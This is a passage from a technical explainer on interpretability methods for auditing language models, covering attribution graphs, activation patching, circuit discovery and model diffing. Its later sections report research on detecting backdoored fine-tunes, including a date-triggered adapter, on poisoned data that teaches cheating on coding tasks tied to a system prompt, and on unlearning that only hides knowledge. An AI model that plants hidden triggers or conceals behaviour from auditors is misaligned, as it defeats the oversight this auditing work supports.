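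Bal also ran a small check on a published dictionary for GPT-2, with 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of those matches was silent, but seven matches are too few to estimate the rate of silent ones.

### Error nodes and exact agreement

To build a graph for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compute the reconstruction error at every layer and token and add it back as a constant, called an error node. With attention patterns and normalisation also fixed, the resulting model reproduces the original model's activations and outputs exactly. Any dictionary would produce this match, even one with no features, because the error nodes would then equal the MLP outputs. Exact agreement therefore isn't evidence that the graph explains anything.

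Error nodes can also conceal interactions. Suppose an MLP computes 3·x1·x2 and the dictionary misses it entirely. When both variables are 1, the graph has an error node with value 3. If the auditor sets x1 to 0, the real MLP's output falls to zero, but the error node stays at 3 because it has no inputs.

Without the error nodes, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases. Each layer's errors change the next layer's input, so the dictionary soon receives activations unlike those it was trained on. The test was harder than ordinary text because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

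Error nodes matter more for some prompts than for others. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for a macro that steals passwords, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to anything in the request. Such text was probably rare in the dictionary's training data, but it is what an auditor of misuse most needs to understand. Shi and colleagues report that in a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged their graphs to give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

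### Variables that act by redirecting attention

A graph can omit a variable even if the dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly. Suppose an attention head in the CV-screening model can copy a value of 1 from the words "career break". The head gives these words an attention weight of 0.9 if the applicant is a woman and 0.1 if not.

| "woman" | "career break" | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
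| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | 0 |
| off | on | 0.1 |
| on | on | 0.9 |

The second difference is 0.8, so the head penalises career breaks mainly in women. For a woman with a career break, the graph shows an edge of 0.9 from "career break" and none from "woman", because the graph treats the attention weight as fixed. Its completeness score doesn't reveal the omission, since a frozen attention pattern isn't an error node.

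Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered three options. The model correctly chose B, 1945. Their graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B", but did not show how the model identified B as correct. They then found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these were crucial. They suspect that the features guide attention to the right letter, but have not worked out the whole mechanism.

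An auditor can look for such variables by running each ablation twice, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to change. In the example, switching off "woman" leaves the head's output unchanged when attention is frozen and lowers it by 0.8 when attention is free to change. The interventions that Ameisen and colleagues used to check their graphs also kept attention frozen and so could not detect such effects.

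Graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt, even though their inactivity may explain the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the names of well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

### Using the reconstruction residual in an audit

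An auditor can start by computing |x − x̂|² / |x|² for every token in a large set of CVs and ranking the results. Dividing by |x|² prevents activations with large norms from filling the top of the list. The auditor should compare each token with others at similar positions, because dictionaries reconstruct the start of a text more easily. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text for this reason.

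The auditor can next read the CVs at the top of the list and look for something they share. Suppose many of them mention both a rural school and an unpaid internship. The auditor can sort CVs into the four combinations of these properties, average the reconstruction residual within each group, and compute the second difference of the averages. Because x = x̂ + e, the second difference of the activations x equals that of the reconstructions x̂ plus that of the residuals e. If the residuals account for nearly all of it, the dictionary has missed a joint effect of the two properties.

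That doesn't show that the model uses what the reconstruction is missing. In this invented example, the behaviour in question is that the model gives CVs with both properties a lower score than comparable CVs. To test whether the missing part contributes to this, the auditor replaces the activation with its reconstruction x̂ and then adds back part of the residual e. Adding back all of e is uninformative, because x̂ + e is the original activation and the behaviour returns automatically. The auditor should restore only the part along the suspected direction, such as the second difference just computed.

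| Activation given to the later layers | Score penalty |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 |
| Reconstruction | 0.10 |
| Reconstruction plus the suspected direction | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction plus an unrelated change of the same size | 0.12 |

The suspected direction restores most of the penalty and the unrelated change doesn't, so the model probably uses something that the dictionary left out. The unrelated change is a better control if it follows the difference between two real activations than if it is random. Engels and colleagues recount that dictionary errors once seemed far more damaging than random changes of the same size, but the gap disappeared when researchers used changes along the difference between two real activations instead.

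Ranking tokens by how much of the activation is unexplained works poorly for finding a missing feature that is rare and has a small effect. Suppose a dictionary leaves 10% of the activation's squared length unexplained on typical tokens, and it has no feature for a trigger phrase that occurs once in a million tokens and adds 2 percentage points to the unexplained share when it does. The average unexplained share rises to 10.000002%. On the trigger it is 12%, which many harmless tokens will exceed.

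A small part of a concept's direction can still control the output. In the J-lens experiments that Shi and colleagues describe, the component of a concept's direction that the lens could express made up only 6–7% of its variance. Swapping this component between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%.

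A dictionary may also reconstruct the trigger from unrelated features, leaving no residual for the auditor to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test with 3,200 known directions in which dictionaries of the same size explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.8. If the trigger never occurs in the auditor's texts, the auditor has nothing to rank.

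## Locating an error inside the network

If an auditor restores one direction of a reconstruction residual and the score penalty returns, the auditor has located part of a behaviour. Activation patching applies the same kind of test to any part of the network, without a feature dictionary. The auditor replaces one component's activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes.

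### Patching one wrong answer

Suppose a language model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinets" with "are" but continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", perhaps because the nearest noun is singular. The two inputs differ in one word and have the same number of tokens, so every position in one corresponds to a position in the other. The auditor defines the measure Y as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose Y is +2 for the input with "cabinets" and −1 for the one with "cabinet".

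The auditor runs the model on both sentences and stores all the activations. The auditor then reruns the failing sentence and, at the last token, replaces one attention head's output with the stored output from the other sentence. Everything after that head runs normally. If Y rises from −1 to +1.4, the model outputs "are", and the replacement has closed 80% of the gap between the two sentences. The auditor repeats this for every head, MLP or neuron and ranks them by the change in Y.

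Researchers call the input with the right answer "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Denoising puts a component's clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that component is enough to restore the right answer. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the right answer depends on that component. Automated searches usually use noising.

The choice of the second input determines which components patching can reveal. The subject is "keys" in both sentences, so a head that only reads the subject has nearly the same output in both runs. Patching it changes almost nothing, even though the model may need that head for every sentence it completes. To find the head, the auditor would have to change "keys" to "key" in the second input.

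### A component's effect depends on the rest of the network

One might expect noising and denoising to give the same ranking, since both swap the same two values. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they measure different quantities. Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one, and let M be the component. Y(a′,M(a)) is the measure when the model runs on a′ but M has its output from a. Denoising gives the pure indirect effect,

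PIE = Y(a′,M(a)) − Y(a′),

and noising gives the natural indirect effect,

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a,M(a′)).

Noising therefore measures the pure effect plus an interaction, NIE = PIE + INT. Subtracting one definition from the other gives the interaction:

INT = NIE − PIE = [Y(a) − Y(a,M(a′))] − [Y(a′,M(a)) − Y(a′)].

This is a second difference. One variable is whether the component's output is clean or corrupted, and the other is whether the rest of the network is clean or corrupted. The table gives invented values for two heads in the example.

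| Quantity | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a), everything clean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Y(a′,M(a)), only the head clean | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Y(a,M(a′)), only the head corrupted | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Y(a′), everything corrupted | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| PIE (denoising) | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| NIE (noising) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| INT | −1.9 | 2.4 |

Restoring head A is almost enough to correct the wrong answer, but corrupting it barely hurts the right answer. This happens if another head does the same job. Head B is useless in the corrupted run but essential in the clean one, which would happen if it needed information from an earlier component that only the clean run supplies. Noising alone would therefore miss head A, and denoising alone would miss head B.

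A transformer can't avoid such interactions by design, because the residual stream carries information past every component to later layers, where nonlinear functions combine it with the component's output. For a smooth measure, Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that

INT = δ_M · H · δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of Y with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore small when the two inputs are very similar, and zero when the later layers only add the two changes.

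To see how much this matters, the researchers ranked all the attention heads of several models by each effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings agree completely.

| Task | Difference between the inputs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one noun, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
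| Gender bias | one word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Indirect object | all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year ("from 1741 to 17…") | first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Later year | first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two rankings are nearly the same on real agreement tasks, so the invented numbers for "keys" and "cabinet" exaggerate the difference between them. But an auditor can't always find an input that differs so little and still gets a different answer.

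The usual test cases do not reveal the problem either. Researchers check methods for finding circuits on networks made with Tracr, a compiler that turns small programs into transformers, because they know exactly how these networks work. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method can therefore do well on these networks without handling the interactions in a trained language model.

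### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied example is how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John sat down to eat, John passed the salt to". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on where it occurs. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer attention away from John, and name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name mover heads push towards the wrong name. The researchers also found backup heads, but only by switching off the name movers as a group.

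Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head on 1,000 pairs of sentences. No name occurred twice in the corrupted sentences. The main name mover had the highest PIE of all heads, 2.58, but its INT was −2.28. Its NIE was therefore only 0.29, which ranked 12th. Another name mover ranked second by PIE and 142nd by NIE. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE, so a search that keeps the components with the highest noising effects would drop some of them.

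Ranking by PIE creates the opposite problem. All nine heads that help to detect the repeated name are among the top 26 by NIE, but only one is among the top 26 by PIE, in 19th place. These heads have nothing to detect in a sentence without a repeated name, and restoring one of them doesn't restore the others.

Because components interact, a large ablation can do less damage than a small one. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 118 heads raise the difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted, so neither figure alone describes their effect.

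Groups can also matter more than their members suggest. In the later-year task, ablating one early MLP lowered the measure by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each partly replaces the other, so testing them one at a time understates their importance. (ProxySPEX, in its application to attention heads, estimates joint effects of this kind from random subsets.)

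### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report INT rather than try to eliminate it. Measuring it takes little compute. For 144 heads, one noising and one denoising run per head makes 288 patched runs per pair of inputs, whereas testing every pair of heads would take 10,296. A large negative value suggests that other components can do the same job, and a large positive value suggests that the component relies on something elsewhere in the network. In GPT-2 small, the values were fairly consistent within the known groups of heads, so they contain information about function.

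The argument is convincing for large INT values and weaker for small ones. One backup head had an INT of 0.002. By the proposed reading, its effect should hardly depend on the rest of the network, yet its effect changed from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (+0.24) when the researchers ablated the name movers. INT compares a network where everything else is clean with one where everything else is corrupted. Ablating one group of heads creates a third situation, which INT does not directly measure. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers all have negative INT, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so their negative values don't come from standing in for the name movers.

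The sign of INT is also ambiguous. The heads that detect repeated names and the negative name movers all have positive INT, but the repeated-name heads work with the S-inhibition heads towards the right answer, while the negative name movers do more harm when the S-inhibition heads are active. The researchers could tell these cases apart because earlier work had established what the heads do. In an unfamiliar model, an auditor could use INT to choose which groups to ablate together, but would still have to run the ablations.

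### Faster searches with gradients

Exact patching takes one run per component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022, has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. For a component n with activation n(a) on the clean input and n(a′) on the corrupted one, the estimate is

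(n(a′) − n(a)) · ∂L/∂n,

where L is the measured quantity and the derivative comes from the clean run. This assumes that L changes along a straight line as the activation moves from one value to the other. The auditor then patches the highest-ranked components exactly. That step removes false positives, but it can't recover an important component that the estimate placed far down the list.

Saturated attention is one source of such false negatives. Suppose patching changes a head's attention score for a word from 8 to −2. The attention weight falls from σ(8) = 0.9997 to σ(−2) = 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at a score of 8, with a slope of 0.0003, so the straight-line estimate of the drop is only 0.003. AtP*, the improved method, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the straight-line estimate only for what comes after them.

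The other source of error is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component may raise the measure directly by 1.0 and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the estimate overstates the decrease by 11%, the total comes to 0.001, a hundredth of the true value. AtP* repeats the backward run once for each layer, ignoring that layer's contribution each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it ignores the layer responsible for the −0.9, the direct effect is no longer cancelled.

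Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components in far fewer runs than patching in random order or in blocks, and the two corrections reduced the number of important components it missed. When they averaged over many prompts, the correction for saturated attention still helped, but the correction for cancellation helped less, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

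They also provide a diagnostic for what the search has missed. The auditor sets aside the top components and patches random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, the auditor compares the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test turns these differences into an upper limit on the effect of any remaining component, such as 0.05 with 99% confidence. The comparison is unbiased only if the components' effects add. Under a simple model of interactions, the bias is small when the subsets are small.

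This limit applies to the noising effect, so it does not prevent the failure in GPT-2 small. A backup head whose NIE is correctly estimated as near zero would pass the test, and the auditor would still not know that the head can take over when another fails.

### Testing whether a circuit explains the behaviour

Edge attribution patching applies the same estimate to the connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections. For each one, the method multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at the other component's input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this misses any connection whose gradient is zero on the clean input. Their variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and the clean input, much as Integrated Gradients does for inputs.

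They judged the resulting circuits by faithfulness. The researcher corrupts every connection outside the circuit and computes

(m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the measure after this corruption, b is the whole model's value on clean inputs, and b′ its value on corrupted ones. With values of 1.4, 2 and −1, faithfulness is 0.8.

On subject–verb agreement, the plain method's circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained no complete path from input to output, and none of its circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges was faithful. It had missed the connection from the input to the first MLP, which EAP-IG scored highly. On the indirect-object task, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while exact patching soon passed 0.8.

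Earlier studies checked automatic methods by counting how many components their circuits shared with circuits that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues found that moderate overlap is weak evidence that two circuits function alike. A circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") and one for naming a capital's country shared 58% of the components found in either. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit's was only 0.2 on categories.

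A circuit search can raise its faithfulness score by leaving out components that hurt the right answer, even though those components may be causing the error. Researchers therefore also test completeness by ablating the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears. On a common scale, a perfect score is 0, which means that ablating the circuit has the same effect as ablating everything. The figures for the indirect-object circuit give −0.29, because ablating its 26 heads does more damage than ablating all 144.

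Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an explanation of what a network's components do. For example, if a head only passes on whether the subject is plural, its output for one sentence with a plural subject should work equally well in any other. The auditor makes many such replacements throughout the network. If the answers get worse, the explanation has left out something that matters.

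### Circuits made of neurons

Heads and MLPs are large units, so an auditor who has located an error in an MLP still doesn't know what went wrong there. Arora and colleagues traced subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B to individual neurons. They used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

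Earlier attempts produced much larger circuits for two reasons. First, researchers treated each number in an MLP's output as a unit, although a neuron spreads its contribution over all of those numbers. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they estimated effects with a noisier method. Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying its change in activation by a gradient from a simplified version of the model, in which attention patterns, normalisation and the gates inside neurons keep their values from the original run. They evaluated the resulting circuits in the unmodified model, so errors in the simplification would lower the measured faithfulness.

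Agreement is an easy case because the inputs followed four sentence templates and it is the task on which the two patching effects ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically. A second test, in which the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, is closer to tracing a mistake. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer. If a model named the wrong capital, an auditor could use such neurons to check whether it had chosen the wrong state or recalled the wrong capital for the right state.

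### Why a model put 9.11 above 9.8

Language models in 2024 often answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* describes this as one of the puzzles researchers studied with Monitor, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. Monitor lists the neurons that influenced an answer, with short descriptions written by a language model. For this question, Transluce found neurons for dates and Bible verses. The model may have treated the numbers as dates or verses, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Users can test this explanation by switching off a whole family of neurons and asking the question again.

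Other researchers attribute the error to how models read numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points to the way numbers are split into tokens. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and so may compare the last tokens, 11 and 8, as if they were whole numbers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) gives evidence that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than as quantities. When Llama 3 8B compared whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit, its accuracy was lowest for differences in the hundreds, at 92%, compared with 97% for the tens and 94% for the units. If the model were comparing quantities, differences in the hundreds should have been the easiest to notice.

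*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) examines how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" The model answered wrongly when the prompt labelled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:", and correctly in a plainer format ending in "Answer:". Both prompts contain the same numbers, so the numbers' tokens and digits can't by themselves explain the difference.

Sandoval also tried other pairs in the question-and-answer format. The model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 3.4 with 3.25, and 7.85 with 7.9. The token explanation predicts errors on all three pairs, and the date explanation predicts errors on at least the first two, since 12 August and 25 March are also dates. The attacks of 2001 might explain the error on 9.11, but not the model's failure on 10.9 and 10.11. Five pairs are too few to identify the cause, and there may be more than one.

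To locate the error, Sandoval copied activations from the successful format into the failing one. The two runs clearly diverged at layer 25 of 32 under the logit lens, but copying whole layers from around that point produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output of layer 10 corrected the answer, and copying it in the opposite direction caused the error. The same replacement at layer 9 or 11 failed.

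The result at layer 10 is useful evidence about one prompt, but Sandoval draws much broader conclusions from it. The paper reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials and a confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, so repeating the same prompt adds almost no information. The replacement also failed on 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair in the test where the error occurred.

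The most surprising claim is that any eight even-numbered heads of layer 10 repair the error, while odd-numbered heads never do. The heads' outputs are added together, so their numbering doesn't affect the computation, and a strict split between odd and even would need an explanation. The paper also states elsewhere that no subset of the 32 heads achieves even partial success. Until someone replicates the finding, an auditor should rely on the layer result but not the head result.

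### Wrong answers despite the right documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. These systems can still fail when the documents contain the answer. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, looked for the cause in attribution graphs, built as before with MLP transcoders and frozen attention patterns. They merged each graph's features by token, so that an edge shows how much one token contributed to another.

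Researchers compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama-3 8B Instruct on each of three collections of questions that require evidence from several passages. The graphs for right answers had longer paths and more connections, and influence in them was less concentrated on a single token. On one collection, right answers also relied more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while wrong answers relied more on the early ones. The graphs for Qwen-3 8B showed similar differences.

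Guo and colleagues then mixed relevant passages with distracting ones. They describe a recurring failure in which the model picks up a passage that superficially resembles the question, and that passage then increasingly determines the answer while the question loses influence. When the model answers correctly, the question continues to constrain which evidence it uses. The wrong answers lack an interaction that the task requires, namely the joint effect of question and passage.

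These differences don't prove that shallow graphs cause the errors, because the right and wrong answers belong to different questions, and a harder question could produce both a wrong answer and a different graph. The frozen attention patterns are another limitation, since choosing which passage to attend to is a large part of this task. The researchers also strengthened the question's influence while the model was answering and report fewer errors, which is stronger evidence for their explanation than the shape of the graphs.

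### Where to repair

The place where patching locates a fault may not be the best place to edit the network. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this for factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to find the layers that carry a fact, and then edited the weights of different layers to change it. The tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

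Patching shows where information that distinguishes two inputs passes through the network, but the best place to repair an error may be elsewhere. A repair has to change the output for a whole class of inputs without changing other outputs. If layer 5 adds 3 to the logit of a wrong answer, an editor can remove that contribution at layer 5 or cancel it at layer 10. Cancelling it at layer 10 may be better if layers in between also promote the wrong answer.

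Removing a harmful component can fail for the reasons INT reveals. Corrupting one of GPT-2's negative name movers raises the logit difference by 1.25, so deleting that head looks like an improvement. But when the name movers are ablated, the same head helps the right answer by 0.27. Deleting it would therefore do harm on any input where the name movers fail.

Most of the repairs described here act while the model is running. Replacing the attention output in layer 10 requires a second run on a prompt known to work. Changing neurons, as Arora and colleagues did for the step from city to state, requires no second run, but it requires a rule for when to apply the change. For example, always switching off neurons for Bible verses might help with decimals but damage answers about the Bible. SHIFT, which removes dictionary features that a person judges irrelevant, avoids this problem because its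 classifier has only one task.

Developers can also train models in which faults are easier to locate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained with most of their weights set to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks, the researchers could prune these models to small circuits whose neurons often corresponded to natural concepts. Fewer connections should make it easier to see what else an edit would affect. However, sparser weights make a model less capable, and the method can't repair an existing model because it requires training a new one.

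Whatever the method, the auditor has to test the repair on inputs that weren't used to locate the fault. For the decimal error, these should include other pairs of numbers, other prompt formats, and questions about dates and verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.8. The repair also has to work when the number with more digits is the larger one. A change that makes the model prefer the number with fewer digits would correct its answer for 9.8 and 9.11 but fail on 9.8 and 9.91.

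## Comparing a model with its earlier version

Repairing a model's weights or training it further produces a new version. An auditor who has the earlier version can compare the two and concentrate on what changed. Suppose the CV-screening company fine-tuned a general language model by training it further on the company's past hiring decisions. If the fine-tuned model penalises career breaks and the general model doesn't, something that changed during fine-tuning must be responsible.

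Anthropic compares this approach, known as model diffing, to the "diff" tools that let programmers review the 50 lines that changed in a million-line program. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect the changes to be limited because fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training. Model diffing is somewhat harder than the software comparison suggests, because fine-tuning can shift nearly every weight slightly. A list of changed weights may cover almost the whole model, so the auditor still needs a way to find the changes that matter.

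### Averaging the change in activations

The simplest method needs only subtraction. Minder and Dumas, with other colleagues, describe it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They run both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and subtract the activations at the middle layer:

δ = h_new − h_old.

They then average δ over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions. Anything specific to one text mostly cancels out, which leaves what fine-tuning added to every text.

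The researchers translate this average difference into words, using either the logit lens or Patchscope, which inserts the vector at the end of a prompt made of repeated words and records the word the model produces next. They also steer the new version with a large multiple of the average difference while the model answers ordinary requests. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its average difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when they steered the model with it, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text about cats and coffee.

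The method was tested on 33 models whose hidden training was known, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and the last was the cat model. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 had to work out the purpose of each model's training, and a second language model graded its answer from 1 to 5.

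| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent can get a grade of 2 without finding what is wrong with a model. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent got a 2 by naming baking as the topic, without finding any of the false claims. The 30% figure is therefore more useful than the 91% figure to an auditor who needs to know the specific problem.

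The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the component of the new version's activation along δ with the old version's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested, and predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of them.

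This explanation also implies that more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it does. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 training documents reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 for any model. Some models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no detectable trace.

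Adding clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on coding tasks, all with a system prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. Its rate of misaligned answers stayed at about 7%. When they added four times as many clean examples under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 16% under the special prompt and did not change under the normal one. In the undiluted data, the task and the special prompt always occur together, so the model can learn to associate cheating with the task. The clean examples contain the task without the special prompt, so in the diluted data the prompt predicts cheating better than the task does.

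These clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, unlike the random web text in the first experiment. But they show how clean data can tie a behaviour to a trigger, and averaging over unrelated text is a poor way to find such a behaviour. For the same reason, the average might reveal that the company trained its model on CVs but miss a penalty that applies only to women with career breaks, since that penalty need not change how the model processes a web page about football.

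### One crosscoder for both versions

A crosscoder can pick out changes that occur only in certain contexts. When the auditor trains one on both versions, each feature has two writing directions, d_old and d_new. If d_old shrinks to zero, the crosscoder uses the feature only for the new version, so it may be something that fine-tuning added. The usual score is

½ · (1 + (|d_new| − |d_old|) / max(|d_new|, |d_old|)).

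It is 1 for a feature that only the new version uses, 0.5 for one that both use equally, and 0 for one that only the old version uses.

Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B before and after its chat training and called a feature "chat-only" if it scored at least 0.9. They found 3,176 chat-only features when they used the standard penalty on feature strength. Most showed signs of one of two errors that the penalty can cause.

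In the first error, the penalty removes a weak contribution. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the new version's activation and 0.3 to the old version's, and the penalty is 0.8 per unit. Representing the old version's contribution would reduce the squared error by 0.09 but add a penalty of 0.24, so training sets d_old to zero. The score is then 1, although the old version has the feature at 30% of its new strength. Without the penalty, the score would be 0.85.

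The second error splits a shared feature in two. If "career break" contributes 1 to each version, one shared feature adds two units of penalty. Two separate features, one for each version, also add two units, so the penalty does not favor the shared one. The researchers found pairs in which a chat-only and a base-only feature pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and calculate how much of it best helps reconstruct the old version's activations. They divide this by the same amount for the new version. A ratio near zero confirms that the feature is specific to the new version. In the first example, the ratio is 0.3. They repeat the calculation on the old version's reconstruction residual to find contributions that the penalty removed, and on the reconstruction itself to find features that other features already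 cover.

A different training objective, BatchTopK, largely prevents these errors. It drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features, with a fixed average number per input across each batch. Training no longer penalizes small but useful directions, and splitting a shared feature uses up two of the limited places instead of one. The chat-only features from this crosscoder showed almost no sign of either error. They included features for false information, personal questions to the model, and several reasons for refusing a request. The experiment shows that these features are more specific to the chat model, but it can't show how many such features the crosscoder missed, because nobody has a complete list of what chat training changed in Gemma.

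### Comparing neurons one by one

Because fine-tuning starts from the old version's weights, every neuron in the new version has a counterpart in the old one. The auditor can therefore compare the two directly. If fine-tuning changes a neuron's activation from a to a′ and its output vector from w to w′, its contribution to the residual stream changes by

a′·w′ − a·w = (a′ − a)·w + a′·(w′ − w).

The first term covers a neuron that fires more or less than before but still adds the same thing, while the second covers a neuron that now adds something else. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in the original training, so descriptions of the old version's neurons remain useful to an auditor reading the new one.

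The researchers applied the comparison to open models with backdoors, with broad misalignment that followed from narrow training, and with preferences absorbed from seemingly unrelated data. They also ran a blind audit, whose results appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 68 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. Ten were clean and 58 had hidden behaviours, such as believing false facts, exploiting flaws in a reward or presuming the user's gender. It examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools.

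| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main directions of weight change | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One adapter made its model generate text about Israeli food only if the year was 2027 or later. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. The main advantage of starting from the weights is that they differ from the old version's even when no prompt contains the trigger.

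The directions of weight change produced the larger gain, from 40% to 61%, and neurons added another 14 percentage points. These percentages cover only the 58 altered models, so they don't include false alarms on the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was both the auditor and the judge, and although it had the training descriptions when judging, it may have repeated some of its mistakes as auditor.

Shone and Dunlap made the same comparison on models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model can score close to guessing on a multiple-choice test and still assign the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. Examining the neurons helped explain why. Some methods had trained the model to disrupt its own computation whenever a text involved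 the subject, much as a backdoor responds to a trigger. Others suppressed the answer shortly before the output. A low test score is therefore weak evidence that a developer has removed a capability.

### Models with different architectures

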